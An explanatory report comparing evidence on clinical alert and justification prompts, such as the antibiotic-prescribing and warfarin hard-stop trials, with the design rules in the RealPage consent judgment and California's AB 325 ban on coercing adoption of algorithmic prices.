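Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, influenza and acute bronchitis, although guidelines advise against it. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested three ways of discouraging this at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All 248 clinicians first received some education about the guidelines. The researchers then assigned each practice none, one, two or all three of the following for 18 months:

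- a screen suggesting treatments other than antibiotics
- a prompt asking the clinician to type a justification for the antibiotic, which went into the patient's record
- emails comparing the clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the "top performers", who had the lowest rates

After the 18 months they switched everything off and followed the same practices for another year. The table shows the share of visits for these illnesses that ended with an antibiotic:

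| | Start of trial | Month 18 | Start of follow-up | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The follow-up begins slightly above the trial's final rates, probably because the researchers estimated the two periods separately.

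Antibiotic prescribing fell by 18 percentage points among clinicians who had to justify it and by 11 points among those who received no prompt. Requiring a justification therefore accounts for about 7 points of the drop, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 9. Comparing clinicians with their peers reduced prescribing by about 5 points. Suggesting alternatives also had an estimated effect of 5 points, but the data were consistent with no effect.

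In a small pilot of the same three devices, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the prescribing rate for these illnesses dropped from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but none of the devices had a significant effect on it. Without a control group, a clinic that had introduced written justifications and compared the two years would have credited them with the whole 19.5-point drop. Acceptance of RealPage's recommendations grew by 11% over six months, but there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell what caused the increase.

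Most of the benefit disappeared after the prompt was removed. At the start of the follow-up year, clinicians who had written justifications were prescribing antibiotics 8.1 points less often than the control group. A year later the difference was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reported that only the clinicians who had received comparison emails were still prescribing significantly less often than the control group. The researchers suggested that clinicians may quickly notice a missing prompt, while the emails could have made careful prescribing part of their self-image. The evidence comes from volunteers at selected clinics.

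The prompt may have changed what clinicians did without changing what they thought. Some had probably been skipping the antibiotic to avoid writing the note. If RealPage's alleged requirement for written commentary worked the same way, acceptance of recommended rents should fall within months of the requirement being removed, and a landlord could check for this.

The antibiotic prompt was also rare. The trial recorded 16,959 relevant visits over 18 months, or about four per clinician per month, and the clinician had to write a reason only if she wanted to prescribe. A property manager who received 60 recommendations each morning and refused half of them would have to write 30 explanations a day. The trial doesn't show that clinicians would have kept reading the prompt or writing honest reasons at that rate.

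### A block that delayed treatment

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as software that either prevents an action outright or allows it only if a third party overrides the block. RealPage's alleged procedure would come close to this definition if a manager's price cut had to wait for her regional manager's approval.

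In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a restriction just short of a hard stop on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications, and Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that researchers have shown to matter. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the software blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. Clinicians in the control group instead dealt with a pharmacist, which was the usual practice.

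The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals and ran from August 2006 to February 2007. The researchers defined the desired response to an alert as not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the block group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

Four patients in the block group then received a needed drug late, two the antibiotic and two warfarin, in what Bell and colleagues call an inadvertent discontinuation. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four was harmed, but the university's review board, which protects patients in research, ended the trial after six months.

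If clinicians in the block group had responded like the control group, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The block therefore changed about 85 orders and delayed treatment for four patients, or one delay for about every 21 changes. It is unclear whether that is a good exchange, because the headline result is a count of orders, not bleeds prevented, and four cases are too few to estimate the rate of delays with any confidence.

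The trial's measure of success also hid the delays. It counted a clinician's decision not to reorder the drug within ten minutes as a desired response, even if she had given up on an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed. The researchers could find the delays only by following the patients.

The review board had first rejected the study because it thought the block would obviously work, so leaving some patients without it would be unethical. After the trial, the two hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the clinician. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. Strom concluded that hospitals should test ordering software as they test treatments, because it can have side effects.

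Hospitals now use milder and stronger versions of the same device side by side. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports the results at one specialty hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels:

| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

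The hospital did not assign the levels at random, and clinicians may have been more willing to drop an order when the problem was serious. Still, a reminder that stops one prescription in a hundred is just another message to dismiss for most clinicians. More than 40% of the hospital's alerts were reminders.

### Why clinicians stop reading alerts

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings because so many of them are irrelevant. Researchers seldom define it precisely and usually measure it by how often clinicians override alerts. Override rates for drug alerts can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), which describes how false alarms make overriding a reflex. Clinicians may then dismiss important warnings too.

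*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) found that 11 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides at one institution. Clinicians overrode those 11 about 95% of the time and the other alerts 74.9% of the time. Some of the 11 were badly designed. One prompted doctors to verify a new patient's medications before the pharmacists had finished their part of the process. Training would not have made doctors heed it, because dismissing it was the right response.

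Timing matters too. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) had opened a chart "with a very specific goal", and a message about resuscitation status was not the priority at that moment. Others reported little fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

Clinicians accept alerts more often when the alerts fit the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied a warning about common painkillers based on the patient's genes. Clinicians accepted it in 1,479 of 2,361 cases, or 63%, but each additional alert made an override more likely. One explanation is that the software repeated the warning at refills, after the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. The software has no record that someone has already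 considered the warning. The paper suggests letting clinicians silence it for a year.

A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless, because an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision (*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, 2026). *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for AHRQ, the American government's health research agency, found that the share of appropriate overrides depended on the type of alert. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), researchers judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts inappropriate. About two thirds were therefore defensible, and forcing clinicians to accept the alerts would have changed those decisions too.

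### What clinicians write when software asks for a reason

Separating good overrides from bad ones would be easier if clinicians recorded why they made them. In practice the records are often close to empty. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where clinicians could pick from a menu of eleven reasons or type their own:

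- In 37.7% of overrides, nobody selected a reason.
- In 43.3%, the reason was "physician approved override", which records that a doctor decided but not why.
- In fewer than 0.5%, the clinician typed something, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Only about one override in a thousand came with readable text, and some of that text just named the doctor who gave the order. The most common menu choice also shows how a list of reasons can defeat its purpose, because clinicians will learn to pick an option that fits every case.

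Slight and colleagues found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Clinicians chose "other" as the reason for 19.7% of overrides but gave an explanation in only 3.6%.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians had overridden 742 of 1,243 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were plans, such as to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They also left 98 free-text comments. Some disagreed with the recommendation, some wrote that the patient could not tolerate the drug, and others thought that another doctor should decide. These comments are useful because each reason calls for a different fix, such as sending the alert to a different doctor.

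The difference is probably due partly to volume and partly to who reads the answer. The kidney alert appeared about a thousand times and the Saudi alerts millions of times. In the antibiotic trial, the justification went into the patient's record. A clinician who types "CCCC" into an override box presumably does not expect anyone to read it.

A required reason can also deter people without informing anyone. Meeker and colleagues measured how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics, so the fall in prescribing doesn't show whether the justifications were informative. RealPage allegedly had an advisor read each commentary within the hour, which should discourage nonsense but might also teach managers which phrases get through. "Nearby construction" looks better in a log than "Gjgfh", but a reviewer could not tell from the log alone whether there was any construction.

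### Why a price is harder to defend with friction

The antibiotic prompt added work to an order that a guideline already advised against. Meeker and colleagues also excluded adults with certain other illnesses or infections, who were more likely to need an antibiotic. A clinician who dropped the prescription to avoid writing a note was therefore usually making the right decision.

No guideline determines whether a manager is right to give up on refusing a $2,060 rent. An owner who wants revenue may reasonably trust the software, but he is relying on the vendor's forecast, while the clinic was relying on a rule that other people had written and tested. Tenants' interest in the rent also conflicts with the owner's, whereas a patient and a doctor both want to avoid a useless antibiotic, even if the patient sometimes asks for one.

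The peer-comparison emails in the antibiotic trial defined top performers as the clinicians who made the fewest inappropriate prescriptions. A vendor that sent managers a similar email would have to decide what counts as performing well. If it ranked them by acceptance, the top manager would be the one who accepted every recommendation, including an increase on the day the city closed the street. Zara's revenue score avoided that problem by measuring what the company wanted, though a manager with a popular collection would score well whatever prices she set.

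Commercial interests can also affect clinical software. The tool in the prescription-benefit trial suggests up to three cheaper alternatives when a clinician orders a drug. Each patient's pharmacy benefit manager, the company that administers the insurance plan's drug coverage, decides which alternatives count as clinically equivalent, and it may gain more from some drugs than from others. But the clinician can see the patient's estimated cost and use her medical training to judge the substitute. A property manager has fewer ways to check a recommended rent.

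The best argument for tolerating friction in pricing is that mistakes do less harm there than in medicine. A three-day delay in giving warfarin exposes a patient to the risk of a clot, while three more days with an empty apartment in the imaginary building cost its owner about $200. A landlord could reasonably accept many such delays to prevent a few expensive discounts.

However, the landlord would have to count the delays to know whether the exchange was worthwhile, and there is no delay to count when a property manager accepts a price to avoid a dispute. Strom's team found delays because they were following patients as well as orders.

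## The RealPage consent judgment's rules for software design

Hospitals can redesign an ordering screen when a trial shows that it works badly. RealPage has to redesign its pricing software because it agreed to a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides accept without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. The Department of Justice filed the proposed text in November 2025. Most of it restricts the private data RealPage may use, but Section V regulates the product's features and can serve as a design specification:

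| Feature | Rule | If the user changes no settings |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-accept | The user must individually set the limits, including the largest increase and decrease | Auto-accept presumably cannot run |
| Cap on how far a recommendation may move from the previous day's (the "governor") | Equal percentages up and down, chosen by the user | Not specified |
| Range of market rents | The user can let recommendations go as far below the range as above it | Not specified |
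| Target number of leases | The software may not reduce it, except by rounding | The rule still applies |
| "Sold-out" mode | The software may use only the building's own information | The rule still applies |
| Refusals | No feature may prohibit, discourage or impede them | The rule still applies |
| Incentives | RealPage may not require or reward acceptance, or reward staff for obtaining it | The rule still applies |

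### Limits that the user has to set

The consent judgment lets RealPage keep selling auto-accept, but the feature must require users to configure its limits themselves. Landlords can therefore no longer end up with limits of 3% a day and 8% a week by default. In its Competitive Impact Statement, the Department of Justice at one point described the rule more loosely, as requiring that users be able to configure the limits. That would change nothing, because RealPage's clients could already do so.

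The rule sets no maximum, so a landlord may enter 50% and never look at the number again. An advisor may also suggest the numbers, and a suggestion made to a new client during setup can work much like a default. For example, if an advisor recommends the old defaults of 3% and 8% to twenty new clients, eighteen might enter them, even though each client sets its limits individually. However, the advisor may not tell clients which limits their competitors chose, because the judgment treats a landlord's settings as competitively sensitive.

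The judgment also leaves unclear what "individually" requires of a company with 30 buildings and six floor plans in each. It defines auto-accept in terms of limits for a floor plan, which suggests 180 separate entries, and a user would be tempted to copy the first entry into the rest.

Read literally, the rule arguably does not cover partial auto-accept. The definition covers a feature that puts a recommended price into effect if the price satisfies the limits, whereas partial auto-accept acts on recommendations that exceed them.

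The governor rule has a similar gap. The judgment defines the governor as a percentage limit on daily changes in the recommendation, but the governor in the complaint sometimes substituted the recent average rent, which is not obviously a percentage limit. RealPage would be unwise to rely on either gap, because it agreed that a court should interpret the judgment in light of its aim of restoring competition, and that the court may enforce a specific term even if the term is not "clear and unambiguous on its face".

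The rule on market rents responds to the complaint's allegation that the software had a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling". If comparable apartments rent for $1,950 to $2,200 and a landlord lets recommendations exceed the top of that range by 10%, to $2,420, the landlord must also be able to let them fall 10% below the bottom, to $1,755. But the rule does not specify the default setting. If the software came with a hard floor and a soft ceiling, a landlord that never opened the settings might keep the arrangement the government objected to. The department's explanation suggests that this would not be allowed, because it says the landlord, not RealPage, must set the maximum percentage.

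The two remaining pricing rules need no decision from the landlord. The first bans software from setting a leasing target below the number of apartments to fill. If the imaginary building has ten one-bedroom apartments to fill, its demand curve gives a rent of $2,000. Software that lowered the target to eight leases would recommend $2,060 and leave two apartments empty. Under the second rule, sold-out mode may no longer copy the highest rent at comparable buildings, but it may use the building's own "historical position", a phrase the judgment does not define. If it means where the building used to stand among its competitors, the calculation would still include some old information about their rents.

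### What counts as impeding a refusal

The consent judgment bars RealPage from offering a product that "prohibits, disincentivizes, or impedes in any way" the ability to reject or override a recommendation. The rule covers any "user's or licensee's" ability to do so, which should protect a landlord's employees as well as the landlord, although the Department of Justice's summary described it as protecting landlords.

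This rule would probably bar RealPage from requiring a written reason for refusing a recommendation, or from holding a manager's price until an advisor agrees. The button that accepts every recommendation at once is a harder case, and the judgment does not mention it. The button does not make refusing any harder, and RealPage could argue that it only makes accepting easier. But if a manager can accept twelve prices with one click and has to refuse them one at a time, she has an incentive, in the ordinary sense of the word, to accept. RealPage could avoid the question by adding a button that keeps all of yesterday's rents.

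Companies do contest the meaning of words like these. The American Antitrust Institute says that in 2020 the Department of Justice asked a court to clarify its 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster, whose terms the department had considered clear. The settlement barred Live Nation, the concert promoter, from threatening to withhold shows from venues that refused to use Ticketmaster. Live Nation argued that telling a venue it might get fewer shows was not a threat. A pricing vendor could similarly argue that showing managers a message about lost revenue whenever they refuse an increase informs them without impeding them.

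### When a record of reasons becomes an obstacle

Under the refusal rule's one exception, nothing in the judgment prevents a property owner or management company from keeping records in RealPage's software about its decisions to refuse. Because the judgment is directed at RealPage, the exception matters in that it lets RealPage provide a place for these records. The department did not discuss the exception when it explained the feature rules.

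Such records can keep an unusual rent from skewing the model, and a landlord can use a year of notes to see which managers' refusals turned out well. But as the antibiotic trial showed, asking for a reason can also change the decision being recorded.

The wording offers one guide to where the line falls, which is that the owner or management company keeps the record. It gives no protection to a record that RealPage demands for its own purposes. No court seems to have interpreted the exception, but the likely results for some common designs are:

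| Design | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A comment box the manager can leave empty | Allowed |
| A required reason that the landlord switches on for its own staff | Probably allowed, although it may deter them |
| A required reason that applies unless the landlord switches it off | Doubtful, because RealPage made the choice |
| A rent that does not change until RealPage's advisor has approved the reason | Probably banned |

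The most difficult case is a landlord that requires its own staff to give reasons for overrides, because the rule protects the property manager and the exception protects her employer. The exception covers keeping a record of her reasons, not delaying the price until she writes one. Software could publish the manager's rent immediately and ask for her reason that afternoon. She would still have to write it, but she would not lose her override by running out of time in the morning.

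RealPage could measure whether a particular box deters refusals. With the landlords' consent, it could make the box optional for a month at a random half of the buildings that use it. If managers there went from refusing 40% of recommendations to refusing 50%, while the other buildings stayed at 40%, the box had been deterring some refusals. The judgment does not require such a test.

### What advisors may still do

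Pricing advisors may still discuss rents and settings with individual clients, as long as they use only public data or that client's own data. RealPage may not require or incentivize clients to accept recommended prices, and it may not reward its employees for getting clients to accept them. The ban covers a "range of prices" as well as a single price, so an employee bonus for keeping clients within 5% of the recommendation would violate it.

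For staff, the ban covers only rewards, so an advisor with no bonus at stake can apparently still urge a client to accept a price increase. RealPage may also be able to pay advisors based on their clients' revenue growth, and an advisor who believes the software raises revenue will then still recommend accepting its prices. A bonus for each client that turns on auto-accept is more likely to violate the ban. It wouldn't depend on any particular price, but the feature's only purpose is to accept prices.

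It is unclear whether the judgment prohibits the alleged "accountability conversation" with clients who resisted wider auto-accept limits. The ban on impeding refusals applies to a revenue-management product, which the judgment defines as software or a service that generates prices or recommendations, and advisors' calls may or may not count as part of that service. The passage allowing individual discussions does not resolve the question, because it is an exception to a separate ban on discussing pricing strategies at meetings of several landlords.

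### Deadlines, monitoring and term

RealPage's deadlines ran from when the court entered a preliminary order, not from the judge's final approval. The parties filed that order with the proposed judgment on November 24, 2025. The ban on incentives applied immediately. Advisors had 60 days to stop sharing other owners' private data, and RealPage had 180 days to change the product's features. If the court entered the order promptly, the 180 days ended in late May 2026.

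The judge approved the judgment at about the same time, according to a May 19 report, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). The November proposal was 36 pages long and WSOC-TV described the approved version as nearly 40, so the two texts are probably similar, though the wording may have changed. The judgment lasts seven years, until about May 2033, but the government may end it after four. During the first five years, the government may also ask the court for further relief if it concludes that the judgment has not fixed the problem.

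A monitor checks compliance for three years, which the government may extend by up to 18 months. RealPage may propose three candidates, but the government chooses the monitor and the court approves the choice. RealPage pays the costs. The monitor may read the software's code, interview employees and examine RealPage's records. RealPage may not retaliate against employees who give the monitor information. That protection could matter more than access to the code, because the monitor could learn from the code whether a comment box is compulsory but not what an advisor said on the phone.

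No monitor seems to have been publicly announced by early October 2026. The first report is due six months after the government approves a work plan, so even if the court had appointed a monitor on the day it approved the judgment, that report might not have been due until about January 2027. The public may never see it, because the government and the monitor cannot disclose the reports outside the executive branch except in legal proceedings or where the law requires it.

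RealPage's own antitrust compliance officer must audit most of the feature rules "on a bi-annual basis", which usually means twice a year. The audit does not cover the ban on incentives, although RealPage's general counsel must certify compliance with all of Section V each year under penalty of perjury. Advisors must also attest that they have not shared other owners' data, but they need not attest that they have left clients free to refuse.

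### Objections and the government's reply

The American Antitrust Institute's comments of February 2026 accept the settlement's goals but question whether its terms will achieve them. The Institute's main objection to Section V is that a recommendation can raise rents even if no landlord accepts it. For example, landlords who expect their rivals to receive the same large recommended increase might each adopt half of it. Making refusal easier would not prevent this. The Institute wants the government to look at the gap between recommended and final prices, which the settlement does not take into account.

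This objection is strong. Section V makes it easier for a manager to act on her own judgment, but it does nothing about anchoring because it does not require the software to ask for her price before showing its own. However, requiring vendors to hide their recommendations until managers had named a price would have been far more intrusive.

The Institute also objected to the data rules. A landlord may still enter private information about its competitors, and RealPage may use it to calculate that landlord's recommendations. This is hard to reconcile with the department's assurance that recommendations will rely only on the owner's own private data and public information. The Institute wrongly claimed that RealPage could also train its models on such data, which the proposal forbids. It also found the judgment's definition of competing properties ambiguous. On one reading, RealPage could keep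 using current data from all of its licensees, though the Institute thought other passages favored a stricter reading.

RealPage may train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases, and it may not use that data to identify effects more local than a state. The Institute expects this to make the software worse at spotting a local downturn, unless RealPage fills the gap with public data such as Zillow's rent figures. The software still uses each building's own current records, which reduces the problem. But if the Institute is right, a manager's knowledge of falling demand in her neighborhood matters more than before, and so does the rule protecting her when she refuses a recommendation.

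The government replied that the settlement fully resolves its concerns, according to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026). The Justice Department's *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026) reports eight public comments and the department's continued support for the judgment. Govly's *DOJ Antitrust Division Response on RealPage Antitrust Case and Software Restrictions* (2026) reports that the reply clarifies ambiguous terms, and Learn Laws' *DOJ Stands Firm on RealPage Antitrust Settlement Amidst Public Scrutiny* (2026) adds that the reply deals only with the federal government's own claims. The Govly and Learn Laws pieces are brief secondhand summaries, and neither describes an answer to the point about refused recommendations. The department had earlier explained that settling avoided the time, expense and uncertainty of a trial.

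### The landlords' judgments and the states

The government has also settled with several of the landlords it sued. The Justice Department's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* lists proposed judgments with Cortland, Greystar and LivCor in 2025. The department filed one with Willow Bridge in July 2026, and the Justice Department filed another with Pinnacle that September. The Willow Bridge proposal and the states' judgment with LivCor contain nearly identical rules on software that the landlord licenses from another company. Those rules are weaker than RealPage's in most respects:

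| | RealPage's judgment | Willow Bridge and LivCor, software from other vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Required acceptance | Banned | Banned |
| Rewards for the client | All incentives banned | Financial rewards banned |
| Rewards for the vendor's staff | Banned | No rule |
| Obstacles to refusal | Banned | No rule |
| Limits on decreases | Must match limits on increases | Banned unless the owner or manager selects them by hand |
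| Auto-accept | User must set the limits | No rule |

A vendor whose software required users to write a paragraph for each refusal could therefore sell it to Willow Bridge, as long as the software did not require or pay for acceptance. The proposal also lets Willow Bridge use any product that meets the standards of the RealPage judgment. A vendor other than RealPage must certify that its product meets either set of rules, so it can choose the easier one. The Department of Justice proposed limits on data but no rule on refusals for the pricing software that Willow Bridge built for itself, so a landlord's own software can make its employees justify every override.

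LivCor's settlement with nine states included a $7 million payment and no admission of wrongdoing, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice* (2026). The judge entered it in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Greystar agreed to pay the same nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reported, but that deal still needed court approval when the judge approved Greystar's federal settlement.

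The RealPage judgment settles only the federal government's claims. North Carolina's case against the company was still active after the judge approved the judgment, and the other plaintiff states kept their right to sue. RealPage's promise to help the government pursue the remaining landlords applies only if the company settles with every state that was a plaintiff when the court entered the preliminary order. The judgment also leaves state and local governments free to impose their own rules, as California has done with a law against coercing businesses to adopt recommended prices.

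## Laws against coercing businesses to adopt recommended prices

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to anyone who uses or supplies shared pricing software in the state, whether for apartments, hotel rooms or gasoline, while the RealPage judgment binds only one vendor. The bill amended the Cartwright Act of 1907, California's main antitrust law.

GovBuddy's *AB 325* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which contains two prohibitions. The first bars anyone from using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The state's Attorney General supported the bill but acknowledged that such price fixing was already illegal. The second prohibition, which is new, bars anyone from using or distributing such an algorithm while coercing another person to adopt a price it recommends. This ban does not require an agreement,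 as Alston & Bird's *California's AB 325 Prohibits Shared Pricing Algorithms and Eases Antitrust Pleading Standards* (2025) points out, so a vendor could break it by coercing a single client.

### Which software the law covers

A common pricing algorithm is any method, computerized or not, that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to recommend or otherwise influence a price. A consultant's spreadsheet formula could qualify. The statute doesn't define competitor data. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), which analyzes the nearly final bill, states that the data may be public or private.

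Yardi's Revenue IQ therefore seems to qualify, because one of the four trends it follows is public asking rents at comparable buildings. The California court's finding that Yardi did not use one client's rents to price another client's apartments would not change that. Software that RealPage has redesigned to use only public information about competitors would probably qualify too.

The law doesn't cover a company's own pricing tool if nobody else uses it. It also doesn't seem to cover a hotel system that uses only each hotel's own bookings, no matter how many hotels license it.

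The coercion ban also covers "commercial terms", which include availability and output. A vendor could be liable for forcing a hotel to adopt a recommended minimum stay, or a landlord to leave apartments empty, even if it did not coerce them on price.

### What "coerces" might mean

The statute does not define "coerces". The best guide to legislators' intent is the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025), which explains that coercion arises when one person imposes negative consequences on another for failing to accept the desired price. Its examples include imposing a financial penalty, withholding a financial benefit, hiding the other person's listings or moving them down, and adjusting the algorithm against that person's interests.

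The committee analyzed the June 19, 2025 version of the bill, which legislators changed before passing it. Business groups had complained that the coercion clause had no link to a common pricing algorithm. The digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 325* (2025) show that legislators later fixed this by specifying that the algorithm must have recommended the price. The groups had also objected to the word "coerces", but legislators kept it without defining it. The committee's explanation therefore still fits the enacted text, although a court need not follow it.

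The committee also cited a standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3408. Vertical Restraints* (2023), which explains coercion in disputes between suppliers and resellers. It describes coercion as conduct that interferes with a reseller's freedom to sell according to its own judgment. Jurors may consider whether the supplier:

- penalized the reseller, or threatened to, for not following its suggestions
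- made an important benefit depend on following them
- required approval before the reseller did something else
- had much more bargaining power than the reseller

A landlord does not resell anything it buys from RealPage, so a court would have to apply the instruction by analogy. But the instruction's existence undermines the business groups' claim that coercion "is not an antitrust concept". The groups also said they knew of no allegation that an algorithm's developer had coerced anyone. Whether they were right depends on whether the pressure alleged against RealPage and Yardi counts as coercion, which the statute leaves open.

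### Five features

No court seems to have applied the new ban to any of the designs below, so the last column gives predictions based on the committee's explanation and the jury instruction.

| Feature | What refusing costs | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-accept on by default | Changing a setting | Not covered |
| Required written reason | Time | Probably not covered on its own |
| Escalation to a superior | Delay, and an awkward conversation | Covered if the vendor can hold up the price, otherwise doubtful |
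| Contract requiring exclusive use | Nothing, if the software accepts overrides | Not covered on its own |
| Lower ranking for refusal | Customers | Covered |

When auto-accept is on by default, it can raise a rent from $2,000 to $2,060 overnight without the landlord ever opening the settings, but nobody has threatened the landlord. Defaults work through inertia, which neither the committee nor the jury instruction treats as coercion. The federal appeals court in Gibson v. Cendyn likewise found no restraint of trade where hotels followed recommendations out of convenience.

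A discount could affect whether auto-accept is coercive. Suppose a vendor takes $50 a month off the license fee while auto-accept is on, so that turning it off costs $600 a year. The committee counted a withheld financial benefit as coercion, but under the jury instruction, jurors must decide whether the benefit is important. Fifty dollars would matter little to a building that collects $288,000 a month in rent but might matter to a host with one spare room, so the same discount could coerce one client and not another.

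Requiring a manager to write a reason each time she rejects a recommended price interferes a little with her freedom to use her own judgment. Twelve commentaries at five minutes each take an hour, but it is a stretch to call that a penalty. The RealPage judgment bans features that impede a refusal "in any way", while the statute uses the much stronger word "coerces", so a compulsory comment box could violate the judgment and still comply with the statute. The case for coercion is stronger if the vendor can reject the reason, because the client then needs the vendor's approval to charge its own price.

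Required approval is one of the four factors in the jury instruction. The instruction would closely fit a system in which a client's price could not take effect until the vendor's advisor agreed to it. When a dispute with a RealPage advisor was escalated, though, the landlord's own regional manager allegedly settled it, so the final decision was the landlord's.

The property manager might see it differently, since she has to explain herself to her boss. Whether she counts as "another person" is uncertain. The Cartwright Act's definition of a person mentions corporations, firms, partnerships and associations, but the act also provides for imprisoning individuals, so it presumably covers people too. But the rent she sets belongs to the landlord. A court would find more evidence that RealPage had pressured the employee than that it had pressured the company.

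The statute bans coercing someone to adopt a recommended price but does not address contracts that require exclusive use of the software. A manager who may quote rents only through AIRM can still enter $2,000 instead of the recommended rent. The answer would be different if the software rejected overrides, or accepted only those within 5% of the recommendation, because using it would then mean adopting its prices. The landlord also agreed to the contract, although that counts for less if it had little choice, and RealPage's large market share would be relevant to whether it did.

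Lowering a listing's ranking because the host refused a recommended price is close to one of the committee's examples. Suppose a rental platform recommends $150 a night, a host charges $180, and the platform moves the listing from the first page of results to the fourth. If bookings drop from ten nights a month to four, the host loses $1,080 a month in revenue.

The platform could answer that it ranks listings by price because guests prefer cheap ones. One way to check is whether the $180 listing would have fallen as far if the algorithm had recommended $180. If it would, the ranking reflects the price rather than the refusal. The ban applies to pressure to lower a price as well as to raise it.

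Ending a client's service, the threat in Harrington and Ortner's model, is harder to classify than any of these. Under the jury instruction, a threat to stop doing business may be coercion, but a unilateral decision not to deal with someone is not. A vendor that warns a landlord to accept more of its recommended prices or lose the software seems to risk liability. A vendor that announces a policy and drops the clients who don't meet it seems safer, even though its clients have the same reason to comply.

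### Why lawyers disagree

The disagreement is mostly about whether "coerces" has its old antitrust meaning. In Kolling v. Dow Jones, a 1982 California case that both the committee and the jury instruction cite, the court explained that a supplier who pressures dealers into accepting restrictions forms an unlawful combination with them. If the new ban covers only that kind of pressure, the Cartwright Act already covered most of it. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* takes roughly this view and suggests that the law may add little in practice.

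In *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, Paul, Weiss reads "coerce" broadly, warning that the ban could reach common incentive structures, including "give-to-get" deals in which a company shares its data in return for data about its industry. That example seems a stretch, because a firm that loses market data for not sharing its own has not been punished for refusing a price. A better example would be a vendor that cut off the data when a client stopped accepting its recommendations.

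Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) treats coercion as a new basis for liability but says it is unclear what evidence would prove coercion. The firm expects the ban on coercion to be less of a risk for ordinary users of the software. In *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion*, Brumfield (2026) says the courts will determine whether the law makes "a small ripple or a major wave".

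The ban's wording may narrow it further, because coercing someone to adopt a price suggests that the person gave in. A manager who receives a threatening call and keeps the rent at $2,000 has arguably not adopted anything. On this reading, the vendor would be liable only for recommendations that clients accepted under pressure.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for three times the damage, but renters face a serious obstacle in proving their loss. A renter who paid $2,060 a month instead of $2,000 for a year lost $720, so she could claim $2,160. She would have to show that her landlord would have charged $2,000 without the pressure to adopt the recommended price, and she has no access to the conversation in which that pressure occurred. The landlord may not want to help her, particularly if the higher rent was profitable.

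A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a corporation from $1 million to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater. It also created civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation in cases brought by the Attorney General or a district attorney. These penalties give vendors a reason to drop legally doubtful designs before any court defines coercion. The business groups feared this when they warned of a chilling effect on useful software.

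### Laws that restrict the software itself

An early version of AB 325 would have banned any pricing algorithm that used or was trained on private competitor data, according to the CalMatters digests. Legislators replaced that ban in stages with the present rules on conspiracy and coercion, and widened the definition to include algorithms that use public data.

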